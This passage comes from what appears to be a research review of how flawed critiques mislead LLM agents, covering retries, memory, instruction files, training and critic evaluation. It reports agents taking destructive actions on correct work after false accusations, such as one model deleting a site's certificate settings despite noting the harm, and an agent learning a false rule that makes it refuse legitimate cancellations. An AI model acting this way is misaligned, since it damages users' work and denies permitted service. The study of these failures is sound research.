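For a critique, that remedy could create a scope problem. "Do not issue store credit" avoids the words "gift card", but it is wrong for a booking that a gift card paid for. Stating the right action avoids both difficulties. Suppose a small airline agent gets to retry the cancellation on a fresh copy of the booking. Its critique could read:

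> The refund at step three went to the wrong place. Refunds for cancelled bookings go back to the original payment method, which for this booking is the credit card, so the $240 should go there. This rule applies only to cancellations; customers who change flights choose which card to use.

Unlike the original critique, this one never mentions the gift card. The program would also replace the failed refund call with a short marker and put the critique in a new message after it. This combination is inferred from separate experiments, none of which tested it as a whole. A frontier model may do as well with the original critique and the full record.

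The rewrite would be a mistake on a live booking. If the $240 has already reached the gift card, an agent that follows this advice will refund the customer twice. Woo and colleagues give a similar warning about retries, since repeating a payment can duplicate it. The critique then has to say where the money is:

> The $240 for this cancellation is on the gift card, but the credit card paid for the booking. Take the money back from the gift card, then refund it to the credit card.

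This version names the gift card because the agent can't undo the refund without knowing where it went. The truthful note that helped GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had the same elements: the mistaken action, the correct value, and a statement that the wrong value was still in place.

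## What happens when a critique is vague, incomplete or wrong?

An agent that follows a critique will also follow any mistakes in it. The damage depends on the kind of mistake and on whether the critique is used for a single retry, stored in memory or used to update the model's weights.

### Four defects in a critique

Suppose the airline adopts the stricter confirmation rule from τ²-Bench. The original attempt now contains two faults: the skipped confirmation and the $240 refund to the gift card. A sound critique would identify both faults and give a repair for each. Here are four defective ones:

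| Defect | The critic writes | What the agent probably learns |
|---|---|---|
| No diagnosis | "You handled this cancellation badly. Take more care." | To ask more questions, perhaps including the right one, and still refund the gift card |
| Missed fault | "The credit card paid for this booking, so the refund should have gone there." | To refund the right card and keep cancelling without confirmation |
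| False diagnosis | "You refunded too much. We keep a $50 cancellation fee." | To refund $190 to the gift card without confirmation, which makes three faults instead of two |
| No repair | "You cancelled too early, and the gift card did not pay for this booking." | To change both steps, after working out how |

Training can make a fault worse if the critique misses it. The method of Zeng and colleagues trains the agent on every turn that its critic marks as sound, so if the critic overlooked a skipped confirmation, training would reinforce that mistake. Imitating a refinement has the same problem, because the refinement fixes the refund but copies everything else, including the skipped confirmation.

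A critique that misdiagnoses the failure will probably do the most harm, because it introduces an error the agent wasn't making before. Leaving out the fix will probably do the least, at least when the agent can find the fix itself.

### One defect at a time

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested similar defects in a model that describes short videos. A model drafted each caption, a trained annotator wrote a critique explaining what was wrong or missing and how to fix it, and the model revised the caption. Of the roughly 20,000 resulting sets of draft, critique and revision, the researchers kept about 5,000 for testing and used the rest to train Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. It learned to write captions, critiques and revisions, and to judge whether a caption was accurate.

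The researchers then had language models damage the experts' critiques in one way at a time, and repeated the training. For the critique "the man is wearing black, not white", the false version changed black to blue, and the version without a repair stated only that the man wasn't wearing white. A third version left out one of the corrections.

The caption score, BLEU-4, measures how many short runs of words a caption shares with the reference caption, on a scale from 0 to 100. Preference accuracy is how often the model rated the revised caption above the draft; guessing would give 50%.

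| Critiques used in training | Caption score | Preference accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert critiques, after a second reviewer's check | 18.2 | 89.8 |
| Expert critiques before that check | 14.8 | 73.1 |
| Repairs removed | 13.4 | 67.2 |
| One correction left out | 12.5 | 56.6 |
| One false point | 12.1 | 47.1 |
| None (training on captions only) | 12.0 | 50.9 |

The order matches the prediction, and it is more striking because the smaller change did more damage. The version without repairs lost every fix in every critique, while the false version had only one point added or changed. That one false point cancelled the whole benefit of the critiques, leaving the model about where it would have been after training on captions alone.

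The defects overlapped somewhat, however. When an expert's critique was a single sentence, removing a correction would have left nothing, so the program substituted a statement that the caption was accurate and needed no edits. It did the same in the version without repairs when a critique contained only suggestions. Some critiques in both groups were therefore false, so omission alone is probably less harmful than the table suggests.

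It is also unclear how much of the other training data changed. The paper's appendix describes changes only to the critiques. But the preference labels depend on the draft and revised captions, and if those stayed the same, it is hard to see why one false point per critique would reduce preference accuracy to chance. A model may have rewritten the captions to follow the damaged critiques. If so, the experiment measured the combined effect of a bad critique and the bad revision it produced, rather than the effect of the critique alone. An agent trained on its own refinements would face the same combination.

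Captioning is also quite different from agent work because it involves no tool calls, and a mistake in a caption doesn't change what the model sees next. The defects may rank in the same order for agents, but there is little reason to expect their effects to be the same size.

Critiques without repairs are common. Cen and colleagues estimate that they make up 47% and 49% of the critiques in two parts of an OpenAI dataset, and 90% of those in MM-RLHF, a collection of feedback on answers about videos. Examples include "Describe him more" and "The answer is incorrect", which only rejects the answer. The annotators in those projects had to criticise answers but didn't have to use their critiques to fix them.

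### Abandoning correct work in a retry

A critique in the prompt affects only one conversation, but it can make the agent undo something it had done correctly.

A mistaken rejection can make a model abandon a correct answer, even if the rejection includes no explanation. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which a model answered questions about chemical reactions and was then told its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers, depending on the stage of training, and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. When it was told its answer was correct, it abandoned only 2% to 3% of its correct answers.

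These rates limit how often a critic can be mistaken before retries do more harm than good. Let p be the share of rejected answers that were actually correct. At the first stage of training, the model abandoned 31% of correct answers and fixed 6.3% of wrong ones, so a retry loses 0.31p and gains 0.063(1 − p). The two are equal when

p = 0.063 / (0.31 + 0.063) ≈ 17%.

The limits at the other two stages are about 22% and 17%. These figures assume that the model responds to deserved and mistaken rejections at the same rates as in the test, where the message did not indicate whether a rejection was deserved.

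Agents can do more lasting damage because they act on the feedback. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces 365 tasks in which an agent either completes some work correctly or takes over correct work from an earlier session. A later message wrongly attributes a problem to that work but doesn't suggest a remedy. The agent has records that support the work, but it can't access the facts that would settle the matter, such as those on a provider's dashboard. A program then replays later events, such as attempts to connect to a website, and counts how many fail.

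Fourteen models damaged the work at rates ranging from 12.5% of runs for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. The rate was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, an infrastructure lead blamed a website's security certificate settings for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that there was no replacement certificate and that deleting the settings would take the site off secure connections, but deleted them anyway. Three other models left the settings alone and asked the provider to check.

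The weakest models usually accepted the blame before they damaged the work. The strongest often cited evidence supporting the existing work and then damaged it anyway, as Claude Opus 5 did in 59% of the runs where it caused damage. On average, agents did about as much damage to work they had just built and checked as to work they had inherited, and they were about 7 percentage points less likely to defend their own work with evidence.

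Because none of the accusations in this test were justified, the results can't show whether the models that resisted were good at recognising false criticism or would have resisted true criticism too.

A critique can also be true and still cause unnecessary changes. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a system that criticises its own plans before it runs them. On 100 simple database tasks, switching off the critique step raised the pass rate from 59% to 64%, or from 61% to 68% when the system had extra rounds to refine its code. The critiques pointed out unlikely problems, such as a search that returns nothing, and the system broke sound plans by guarding against them. With only 100 tasks, differences this size could be due to chance, but the explanation is plausible. The paper recommends keeping the critique step for more complex work.

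### False lessons in memory

An agent that stores a lesson retrieves it whenever a similar task comes up. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied the effects of this kind of reuse over hundreds or thousands of tasks. One of their agents wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Each agent retrieved its most similar past attempts and used them as examples. The memories held attempts rather than critiques, but a bad critique can still affect later tasks if an attempt it shaped is stored.

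The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this "experience-following". This helps if the stored attempt was correct, but otherwise the agent copies the error. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly under different rules for adding memories.

| What the agent could retrieve | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
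|---|---|---|---|
| The initial examples only | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Also every new attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Also new attempts that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Also new attempts that matched the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing every attempt led to worse performance than adding nothing to memory. Flawed attempts became examples for later ones, so to measure how much of the harm came from copied errors, Xiong and colleagues had the driving agent retrieve the same examples with correct outputs in place of the stored ones. As the memory grew, the agent using flawed examples fell further behind the one using corrected examples, both when every attempt was stored and when a language model chose what to keep.

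The airline agent could fall into the same pattern. Suppose a critic wrongly tells the agent that it should not have cancelled a booking, and the agent stores the lesson "Do not cancel same-day bookings." It refuses the next customer, and the record of that refusal becomes an example of how to handle such requests. Because the agent no longer cancels these bookings, it never sees a cancellation succeed. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the same problem in an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain software call always fails. The agent then avoids the call and never finds out that it works.

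Agents that write their own critiques can stay stuck when those critiques miss what they need. *Honest Lying* (2026) examined the Reflexion method of Shinn and colleagues on household tasks. In 16 environments where the agent got stuck, none of its 121 stored reflections mentioned the object it needed. Agents that repeated their reflections more tended to need more attempts. In some environments, the agent could solve the task without any memory but did worse with it.

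How often does a false lesson break something that used to work? Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, collected 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three of its runs without memory. The lessons came from models that read past attempts and knew only whether each had succeeded, so they had to guess the reason. A judge model linked 52% of the failures to a lesson the agent had followed:

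- In 20% of all the failures, the lesson was wrong.
- In 12%, the lesson was valid but didn't apply to the task.
- In 13%, the agent misused a valid lesson.
- In 8%, the agent overlooked a better lesson.

In one household task, an agent saw a false lesson that the job was finished once an object sat beside a lit lamp. The attempt that produced the lesson contradicted it, but the agent saw only the lesson.

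Despite these failures, memory can still help on balance if it contains enough good lessons alongside the false ones. Agents vary from run to run, and when rerun without memory, they failed 9.7% of the tasks they usually solved. With lessons written separately from each attempt, they failed 6.5%, and the average score rose from 79.5 to 87.0.

Coding agents show similar problems. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) examined 76 programming tasks that agents could reliably solve without memory, and traced 115 failures on them to memory across five memory systems. The agents tended to accept a remembered solution without checking whether it suited the current task. The least common of the four problems identified was sticking with a memory after evidence had contradicted it.

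### Instruction files

Developers often put lasting corrections in an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which tells a coding agent how to work on a project. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes these files as a persistent memory that saves developers from repeating the same rules in every session. A wrong correction in an instruction file can affect any task in the project, whereas an agent normally retrieves a separately stored memory only for similar tasks.

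Context files such as AGENTS.md seem to have modest benefits. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that four coding agents generally followed the files' instructions and tested and explored more as a result, which raised costs. Files written by developers slightly increased the success rate and files written by models slightly reduced it, but neither effect was statistically significant. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no measurable improvement in correctness in three Python projects, though the study could have missed a benefit smaller than 10 to 15 percentage points.

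Neither study tested false instructions, but Mao and colleagues did. When a false accusation was part of the project's own context, such as an AGENTS.md file, agents accepted it and made a damaging change in 39.7% of runs. They seem to have treated it as a project rule rather than a claim to check.

### False lessons in the weights

Training on a critique changes the agent's behaviour without leaving text in the model that anyone can find, question or delete. If the airline trains its agent on "You should not have cancelled", the agent will start refusing cancellations, but the staff would see only more refusals, which could have many causes. To undo the lesson, they would have to identify the bad critique, return to an earlier version of the model and train it again without that critique.

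Random errors partly cancel over many critiques, but a critic who always misreads the cancellation rule pushes the agent the same way every time.

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) presents a method that would make lessons stored in a model's weights easier to remove. The agent reflects on a failed attempt and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that it can load or leave out. It keeps the adapters in a library and reuses them for similar mistakes. An operator could delete a bad adapter without losing the others. But nobody can read a lesson from an adapter's numbers, so the operator would need to store the original reflection with it.

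The table compares what happens to a mistaken critique in each place.

| Where the critique goes | Which customers it affects | How the error can spread | How staff can find it | How they can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One retry | The current one | Through actions the agent takes | Read the conversation | Reverse the actions |
| Memory | Those with similar requests | Through new records and lessons | Check which lessons the agent retrieved | Delete the lesson and the records it shaped |
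| Instruction file | All of them, until someone edits the file | Through the work the agent leaves behind | Read the file | Edit the file and redo the work |
| Weights | All of them | Through any behaviour that shares the weights | Test the agent | Restore an earlier model and retrain it |

None of these studies tested the same wrong critique through all the routes, so the comparison is based on how each route works, not measured harm. A critique that lasts longer usually does more harm, but a single retry can do the most if the agent takes an irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

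### When is a wrong critique worse than a bare rejection?

A vague critique is roughly equivalent to telling the agent only that it failed. A false critique can be worse because it directs the agent away from the real fault. How much worse depends on how much the agent trusts the critic.

Go back to the five equally likely candidate faults, and suppose the agent believes that the critic names the true fault 80% of the time. After reading her critique, it gives the named fault a probability of 80% and each of the others 5%. If she is right, the probability of the true fault has risen from 20% to 80%, a gain of log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2 bits. If she is wrong, it has fallen from 20% to 5%, a loss of log₂(0.2/0.05) = 2 bits. With a true accuracy of a, the average gain is

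2a − 2(1 − a) = 4a − 2 bits.

If the critic really is right 80% of the time, the agent gains 1.2 bits on average, as calculated earlier. At 50% the average gain is zero, and below that the agent would be better off with a bare rejection. The more the agent trusts its critic, the more often the critic has to be right. An agent that is 99% sure of its critic gains 2.3 bits from a correct critique but loses 6.3 from a wrong one, so the critic has to be right about 73% of the time for the agent to break even.

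A critic can be right much less often and still help if the agent can test the diagnosis. With only bare verdicts, the agent needs 2.4 further attempts on average to identify the fault. If it tests the critic's suggestion first, it needs one attempt when the critic is right and three when the critic is wrong. A wrong critique therefore adds only 0.6 of an attempt, and the critic reduces the average number of attempts if she is right more than 30% of the time. A false diagnosis does fairly little harm when the agent can retry safely and learn the result, but it does much more on a live booking or in training that never checks whether the advice worked.

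There is little experimental evidence on how a flawed critique compares with a bare rejection. In the captioning study, false critiques had about the same effect as no critiques, but no group received bare rejections. The mathematics experiment by Kapusuzoglu and colleagues comes closer to this comparison. Irrelevant critiques did more harm there than a generic sentence, though the gap was large only on a small test.

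### Checking critiques against outcomes

The most direct safeguard against a bad critique is to test whether following it leads to success. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses this test before training a strong model on critiques from a weaker one. The strong model revises its answer after reading each critique, and the method keeps the critique only if the revised answer is correct. The critique must also pass a separate check for relevance and usefulness, because a revision can succeed for reasons unrelated to the critique.

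In the airline example, the outcome check would catch the false diagnosis, since a $190 refund to the gift card still fails. The critique "Take more care" might pass the outcome check if the agent happened to get everything right on its second try, so the relevance check would have to catch it. A critique that doesn't mention the skipped confirmation would pass both checks if the grader looked only at the refund.

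The check depends on the grader's accuracy. Xiong and colleagues tried deleting memories that had repeatedly led to poor results. When the grader compared results with the correct answers, deletion improved all three agents, by 0.9 to 4.3 percentage points. When a language model judged the results, deletion improved the hospital agent's performance by 0.7 points but lowered the driving agent's by 3.0 and the network agent's by 7.6, probably because the judge removed good examples as well as bad ones.

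### Expiry and deletion

Xiong and colleagues also tried removing memories that the agent had rarely retrieved in recent tasks. This cut the size of the memory by 60% to 85% and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points. But it is a poor defence against false lessons. The airline agent would retrieve "Do not cancel same-day bookings" whenever a customer asked to cancel one, so that lesson would be among the last removed. A fixed expiry date would eventually remove it, but would also remove the sound lessons from the same day.

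Deleting a false lesson may not be enough, because the attempts it influenced are still in memory. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent can read those attempts, infer the same rule again and store it as new. If the airline deletes the lesson about same-day bookings but keeps the records of refusals, the agent may conclude from them that it should refuse. Wang and colleagues found links between earlier and later rules that fit this account, but they don't claim to have shown that the earlier rules caused the later ones.

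One remedy is to store attempts and their outcomes but no rules. The agent writes guidance for each task from the relevant attempts, when it needs any, and discards it afterwards. In tests on household, shopping and science tasks with three models, agents succeeded 49.0% of the time with stored rules, 53.5% with stored attempts, 49.3% with both, and 59.9% with temporary guidance, averaged over the nine combinations of task type and model. Adding stored rules to stored attempts lowered the average. The agents with temporary guidance also learned which kind to write for each task, so discarding the rules may explain only part of their lead. The stored attempts can still mislead the agent, since discarding guidance doesn't change them.

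Lee and colleagues keep the lessons but link each one to the attempt it came from. The agent can open that attempt if a lesson is unclear, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failure. Agents with these links failed on 4.5% of the tasks they usually solved without memory, compared with 6.5% for agents with the same lessons but no links. The average score rose by 3.2 points, and each task cost about 17% more. The links let the agent see what a false lesson was based on, though they don't correct it. For example, an airline agent that opened the original conversation would see that the booking was made that morning and that the policy allowed the cancellation.

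### Requiring evidence or asking the critic

Mao and colleagues tested safeguards that apply when an agent is about to undo its work. In pooled results from GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each running in four agent programs, agents without a safeguard damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs. The rate fell to 13.2% when their instructions required new evidence that they could check in the workspace before any reversal. It fell to 11.9% when the program blocked reversals until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time, and to 10.8% when the program blocked them only after the agent had shown signs of giving in or ignoring evidence.

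These are large reductions, but the test favours the safeguards. Every accusation was false, and the researchers put the decisive facts outside the workspace, so a rule requiring evidence from the workspace was almost certain to give the right result. The same rule could stop an agent from accepting a true critique. For example, a correct complaint about a payment might depend on a bank record only the critic can open.

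Asking the critic would help the agent tell these cases apart. The airline agent could reply, "The customer booked this morning, and our policy lets me cancel on the same day. Which rule did I break?" A mistaken critic could then withdraw the complaint, and a critic with hidden information could share it. Mao and colleagues treat asking for the missing evidence as the correct response to an accusation, but they didn't test whether prompting agents to ask would reduce the damage.

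The captioning study indirectly supports going back to the critic. Its annotators saw the revision each critique produced and edited the critique until the caption was accurate. The model learned more from critiques that a second reviewer had also checked.

Questions take up the critic's time, so an agent should probably ask them only when a critique conflicts with its own evidence or calls for an irreversible action. If the critique will be used for training, any questions should come before then, while someone can still connect the advice to the attempt it was about.

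## How are critics trained and tested?

A critic must be able to judge whether an attempt is wrong and to give advice that leads to a right one. A critic of the airline agent could correctly reject a gift-card refund and then recommend a bank transfer, which is also wrong. Another could give excellent advice about misdirected refunds but reject refunds that went to the right card.

In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people rate critiques from an earlier benchmark, which counted a critique as good if its verdict on an answer was correct. The verdicts were correct 81.3% of the time, but people rated about a third of the critiques with correct verdicts as low-quality and most of those with wrong verdicts as high-quality.

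### Training the verdict before the advice

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained critics for mathematics problems. A separate model, the solver, answers a problem, reads the critique and revises its answer. The solver stays the same while the critic learns.

The first two rewards depended only on the solver's answers, and each produced a critic whose verdicts improved for one kind of answer, correct or wrong, and got worse for the other. One reward gave the critic 1 whenever the revised answer was correct. That critic became too cautious, spoiling fewer correct answers but getting little better at fixing wrong ones. The other reward gave 1 for fixing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a correct one. That critic fixed more answers but didn't learn to leave correct ones alone.

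Critique-RL therefore has two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward V, which is 1 if its verdict on the original answer is right and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns

R(y′) + β₁V,

where R(y′) is 1 if the revised answer is correct. Both stages also penalise the critic for drifting too far from its starting point. The paper gives β₁ as 0.2 in the main text and 0.9 in an appendix, so it's unclear how much the verdict counted. A right verdict with useless advice would earn 0.2 in one case and 0.9 in the other.

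The critic's suggestions remain poor after the first stage because the reward depends on whether its verdict is right, not on the quality of its advice. In one of the paper's examples, the critic detected an error after the first stage, but its suggestion led the solver to another wrong answer. After the second stage, it detected the same error and its suggestion led the solver to the correct answer.

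The table shows results in per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, with Qwen2.5-3B as both critic and solver.

| Critic | Correct verdicts | Correct answers after revision |
|---|---|---|
| None (first answers only) | – | 36.9 |
| Fine-tuned on example critiques | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| After the first stage | 78.7 | 45.9 |
| After both stages | 82.8 | 48.6 |
| After the second stage alone | 79.7 | 47.6 |

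The first stage improved verdicts by 12.2 points but answers by only 1.7. Skipping it lowered the score by just one point on this test, but by 2.8 on another set of problems.

Xi and colleagues also measured the advice separately by having an outside checker supply perfect verdicts. The solver then reached 48.4% with the fine-tuned critic and 53.3% with the two-stage critic, so training had improved the advice as well as the verdicts.

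With Qwen2.5-7B, training a critic and leaving the solver unchanged gave 58.4% on MATH, compared with 49.8% for training the solver with ordinary reinforcement learning. But the critic's solver gets a second attempt, so a fairer comparison is SCoRe, a method that trains a model to correct itself, which reached 56.5%. The trained critic can also help other solvers. It raised the much larger Qwen2.5-72B from 79.1% to 80.3% on a related test.

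### Rewarding the critic for a better second attempt

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to comment on programs, which another model then revised. The critic's reward depended only on the revised program, and was 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise.

Training applies GRPO to several critiques of the same program. If the critic writes eight and two lead to a passing program, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each successful critique then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each of the others gets about −0.6.

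Before this stage, the critic learned to imitate critiques written by a model that was given test results. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems. The last two columns are percentages of all programs.

| Feedback before one revision | Passed | Changed from failing to passing | Changed from passing to failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 7.88 | – | – |
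| Untrained critic | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Critic after imitation | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| Untrained critic that sees test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |

Reinforcement learning raised the pass rate by 3.4 points over imitation, and nearly two-thirds of that gain came from breaking fewer correct programs. But the critic's score for judging programs barely changed, from 68.6 to 69.1. This fits Xi and colleagues' finding that rewarding the second attempt does little to improve the critic's verdicts. It also shows that a critic can do much less harm without judging much better, perhaps by giving safer advice.

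More rounds helped, with diminishing returns. After two rounds 14.2% of programs passed, and after three 15.2% did. If the trained critic had fixed and broken programs at the same rates in each round, the figures would have been 15.0% and 17.8%. Later rounds probably helped less because the first round had fixed the easiest programs.

Many tasks have no tests to pass. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) reward a critique by how often a judge prefers the revised answer to the original. A model writes five revisions from each critique, and the judge compares each one with the original twice, once in each order. A comparison scores 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 if it declares a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. The reward is the average of the ten scores, so six wins for the revisions, two ties and two losses earn (6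 + 1)/10 = 0.7.

They compared this method, Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization, with one in which the judge chose directly between critiques. Both methods started from the same five critics and covered conversation, summaries, question answering, mathematics and code. On average, the revised answers scored 70.7 out of 100 against the originals before training, 73.3 after training on direct choices between critiques, and 81.0 after training on revisions. A critique that a judge likes may therefore do little to improve an answer. The two methods also used different training losses, which may explain part of the gap.

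The two rewards differ when the original work is already correct. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, a critic receives the full reward for leaving a passing program unchanged. Under the preference reward, a critique that changes nothing receives only about 0.5, while one that prompts a cosmetic change the judge likes can receive 1. Preference rewards could therefore encourage trivial complaints.

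### When an agent outgrows its critic

A critic trained on an agent's early mistakes can become less useful as the agent improves. Suppose the airline agent at first sends most refunds to the wrong card, and its critic learns to warn about that. Later, the agent handles refunds well but miscalculates fare differences. The refund warning no longer helps, and the agent may waste effort following it.

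In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined whether the causes of agents' failures changed during training in four simulated environments. They collected failures from early, middle and late in training, had Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose each one, and grouped the diagnoses by meaning. The most common causes changed, although some errors in household and science tasks persisted.

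Their method, ECHO, trains the critic and the agent together:

1. The agent attempts a task, and a grader scores the attempt from 0 to 1.
2. The critic reads the attempt and its score, then writes eight critiques.
3. The agent starts again eight times, with one critique in its prompt each time.
4. The scores of the new attempts train both the agent and the critic.

If the first attempt scores s and the second s′, the critic's reward is

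ln( (1 − s + 0.1) / (1 − s′ + 0.1) ).

Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 gives a reward of about 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 gives about 0.29. This is meant to reward the critic for finding small faults in nearly perfect work. However, training compares eight critiques of the same first attempt, so s cancels out. The formula can only change how much differences among the second attempts count, and it has no effect when every score is 0 or 1.

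The table compares ECHO with ordinary GRPO and with a version of ECHO whose critic doesn't learn. The scores are out of 100.

| Agent and training | WebShop (shopping) | ALFWorld (household tasks) | SciWorld (science experiments) | DeepSearch (research questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, ECHO | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |
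| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 83.6 | 89.5 | 81.2 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, frozen critic | 85.0 | 92.5 | 72.2 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ECHO | 90.0 | 93.8 | 85.6 | 46.8 |

Training the critic and agent together worked best in every case. On the science tasks, a frozen critic was worse than no critic for both agents. But the frozen critic seems to have had no training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of outdated advice from the effect of using an untrained critic. A cleaner test would train the critic alongside an early agent and then freeze it.

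On WebShop, retrying a task with a critique raised the score by 5.4 to 7.5 points, while retrying without one raised it by less than one point on average. Retrying alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement. But the critic was always given the official score, so these results don't show whether it could tell a failed attempt from a successful one.

### Is a better answer proof of a good critique?

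*RealCritic* tests critics by the same principle that these methods use to train them. It contains 2,093 answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions, about half of them wrong. A model critiques each answer and then writes its own correction. Tang and colleagues count the critique as good if the correction is right, so a model that never changed an answer would score about 50%.

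GPT-4o scored 55.1% and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 65.6%. But GPT-4o answered 58.6% of the questions correctly when it solved them directly, so it would have scored higher by ignoring the answers it had to criticise. The same was true of three of the other five models. Because the same model writes the critique and the correction, the score depends heavily on how well it solves problems. The researchers tuned their prompt and added a check to discourage models from simply solving the problem again, but a model can still use any knowledge it has of the solution.

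The self-criticism scores have a similar problem. Only o1-mini improved its own answers on average. On college mathematics, its accuracy rose from 20.1% on its first answers, about half the rate of the other models, to 44.1% after self-criticism. A formatting problem in the first answers could explain much of that gain.

Separating the solver from the critic doesn't fully solve this. Xi and colleagues paired a critic trained only by imitation with a stronger reasoning model as the solver on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions. The solver's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 29.8%, although the critic's verdicts were right only 24.4% of the time. A critic that approved everything would have been right 21.6% of the time, so this one probably approved nearly every answer. The fully trained critic's verdicts were right 51.1% of the time, but it raised the solver's accuracy only to 30.4%,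 so most of the gain evidently didn't depend on finding the error.

In other cases, successful critiques were usually sound. The researchers gave GPT-4o 600 critiques that had helped correct a wrong answer, along with the reference solutions, and it rated 93.3% of the critiques as high-quality. Because the audit covers only successes, it leaves out good critiques that the solver failed to use, which were common in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues.

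The agent's strength affects the evidence. In an invented example, half of the critiques name the true fault and half name a false one.

| | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds after a true critique | 80% | 30% |
| Succeeds after a false critique | 60% | 5% |
| Share of successes that followed a true critique | 57% | 86% |
| Share of failures that followed a true critique | 33% | 42% |

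The chance that a critique was true rises only from 50% to 57% when the strong agent succeeds, and falls only to 42% when the weak agent fails. Training on such outcomes would eventually lead a critic to favour true critiques with either agent, but a test that judged each critique by a single outcome would often be wrong.

### Testing the diagnosis itself

Testing whether a critic can diagnose failures requires attempts with known faults. Testers could take successful attempts, plant one fault in each, and confirm that the attempt now fails. They could then check whether the critic names the planted fault. The test set should also include attempts without faults, to catch false complaints, and attempts with two faults, to catch omissions.

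To find out whether an agent uses the diagnosis, the testers could have it retry the same task after different messages. In the airline example, where the true fault is the gift-card refund, the comparison could look like this:

| What the agent reads before it retries | What a success would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A second try was enough |
| "Incorrect" | Knowing that it had failed was enough |
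| A critique of an unrelated booking | Any detailed comment was enough |
| A critique that falsely blames the cancellation | The agent found the refund error itself |
| The true critique | The diagnosis helped, if success is more common than in the other rows |

The true critique in this comparison should leave out the repair, or the agent could succeed by copying the right action. The agent should also be a different model from the critic, and the testers should use both weak and strong agents.

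Li and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro check whether each new attempt resolved the issue named in the critique. Excluding unclear cases, the share of attempts that resolved it rose from about 75% early in training to between 90% and 95% later. This shows that the agents increasingly followed their critiques, but an agent that followed a false diagnosis would also score well.

Testers can also check a diagnosis without relying on an agent to understand it. They could return the airline's database to its state just before the refund, send the money to the credit card instead, and let the task continue. If the attempt now passes, the refund was at fault. This check requires an environment they can reset, and an attempt with a second fault would still fail after a correct repair.

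### Invented faults and trivial complaints

People can check directly whether a fault exists. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, the critic in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), on errors that people had identified in code. Yu and colleagues object that such human annotations are expensive and uneven in quality, which is one reason later methods base the reward on the revision instead.

Correct answers that become wrong after a critique are indirect evidence that the critic invents faults. In *RealCritic*, half of the answers to the GPQA science questions were correct, but only 30.5% were correct after GPT-4o had criticised and rewritten them. Even if GPT-4o fixed none of the wrong answers, it must have spoiled at least 39% of the correct ones. The minimum for Qwen2.5-72B was 46%. Some of those critiques may have found real faults, because Tang and colleagues chose correct answers from weaker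 models, whose reasoning often contained mistakes. A critic could spot such a mistake and then reach the wrong conclusion.

Training can make a critic more or less likely to mislead the model that revises the work. After Xie and colleagues trained a programming critic to imitate example critiques, it led that model to break 38% of the programs that had passed. After reinforcement learning, the figure was 11%. The rate after imitation may have been high because the example critiques drew on test results that the critic couldn't see when it was used. It may have learned to report specific failures without evidence.

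More recent models can avoid inventing faults under some conditions. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely invented them in Liang and colleagues' experiments until it had a note about a user's earlier complaint. Telling a critic to look for faults without mentioning that there may be none could have a similar effect. ECHO tells its critic to return "none" after a perfect score and otherwise to give at most two suggestions.

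Trivial complaints are harder to detect from outcomes. If a critic correctly objects to the gift-card refund and also calls the agent's message too curt, the retry can still pass and earn the critic the full reward. The agent may then learn to write longer messages that no customer wanted. To discourage trivial complaints, the reward would have to include a penalty for each complaint that people or a reliable check had rejected.

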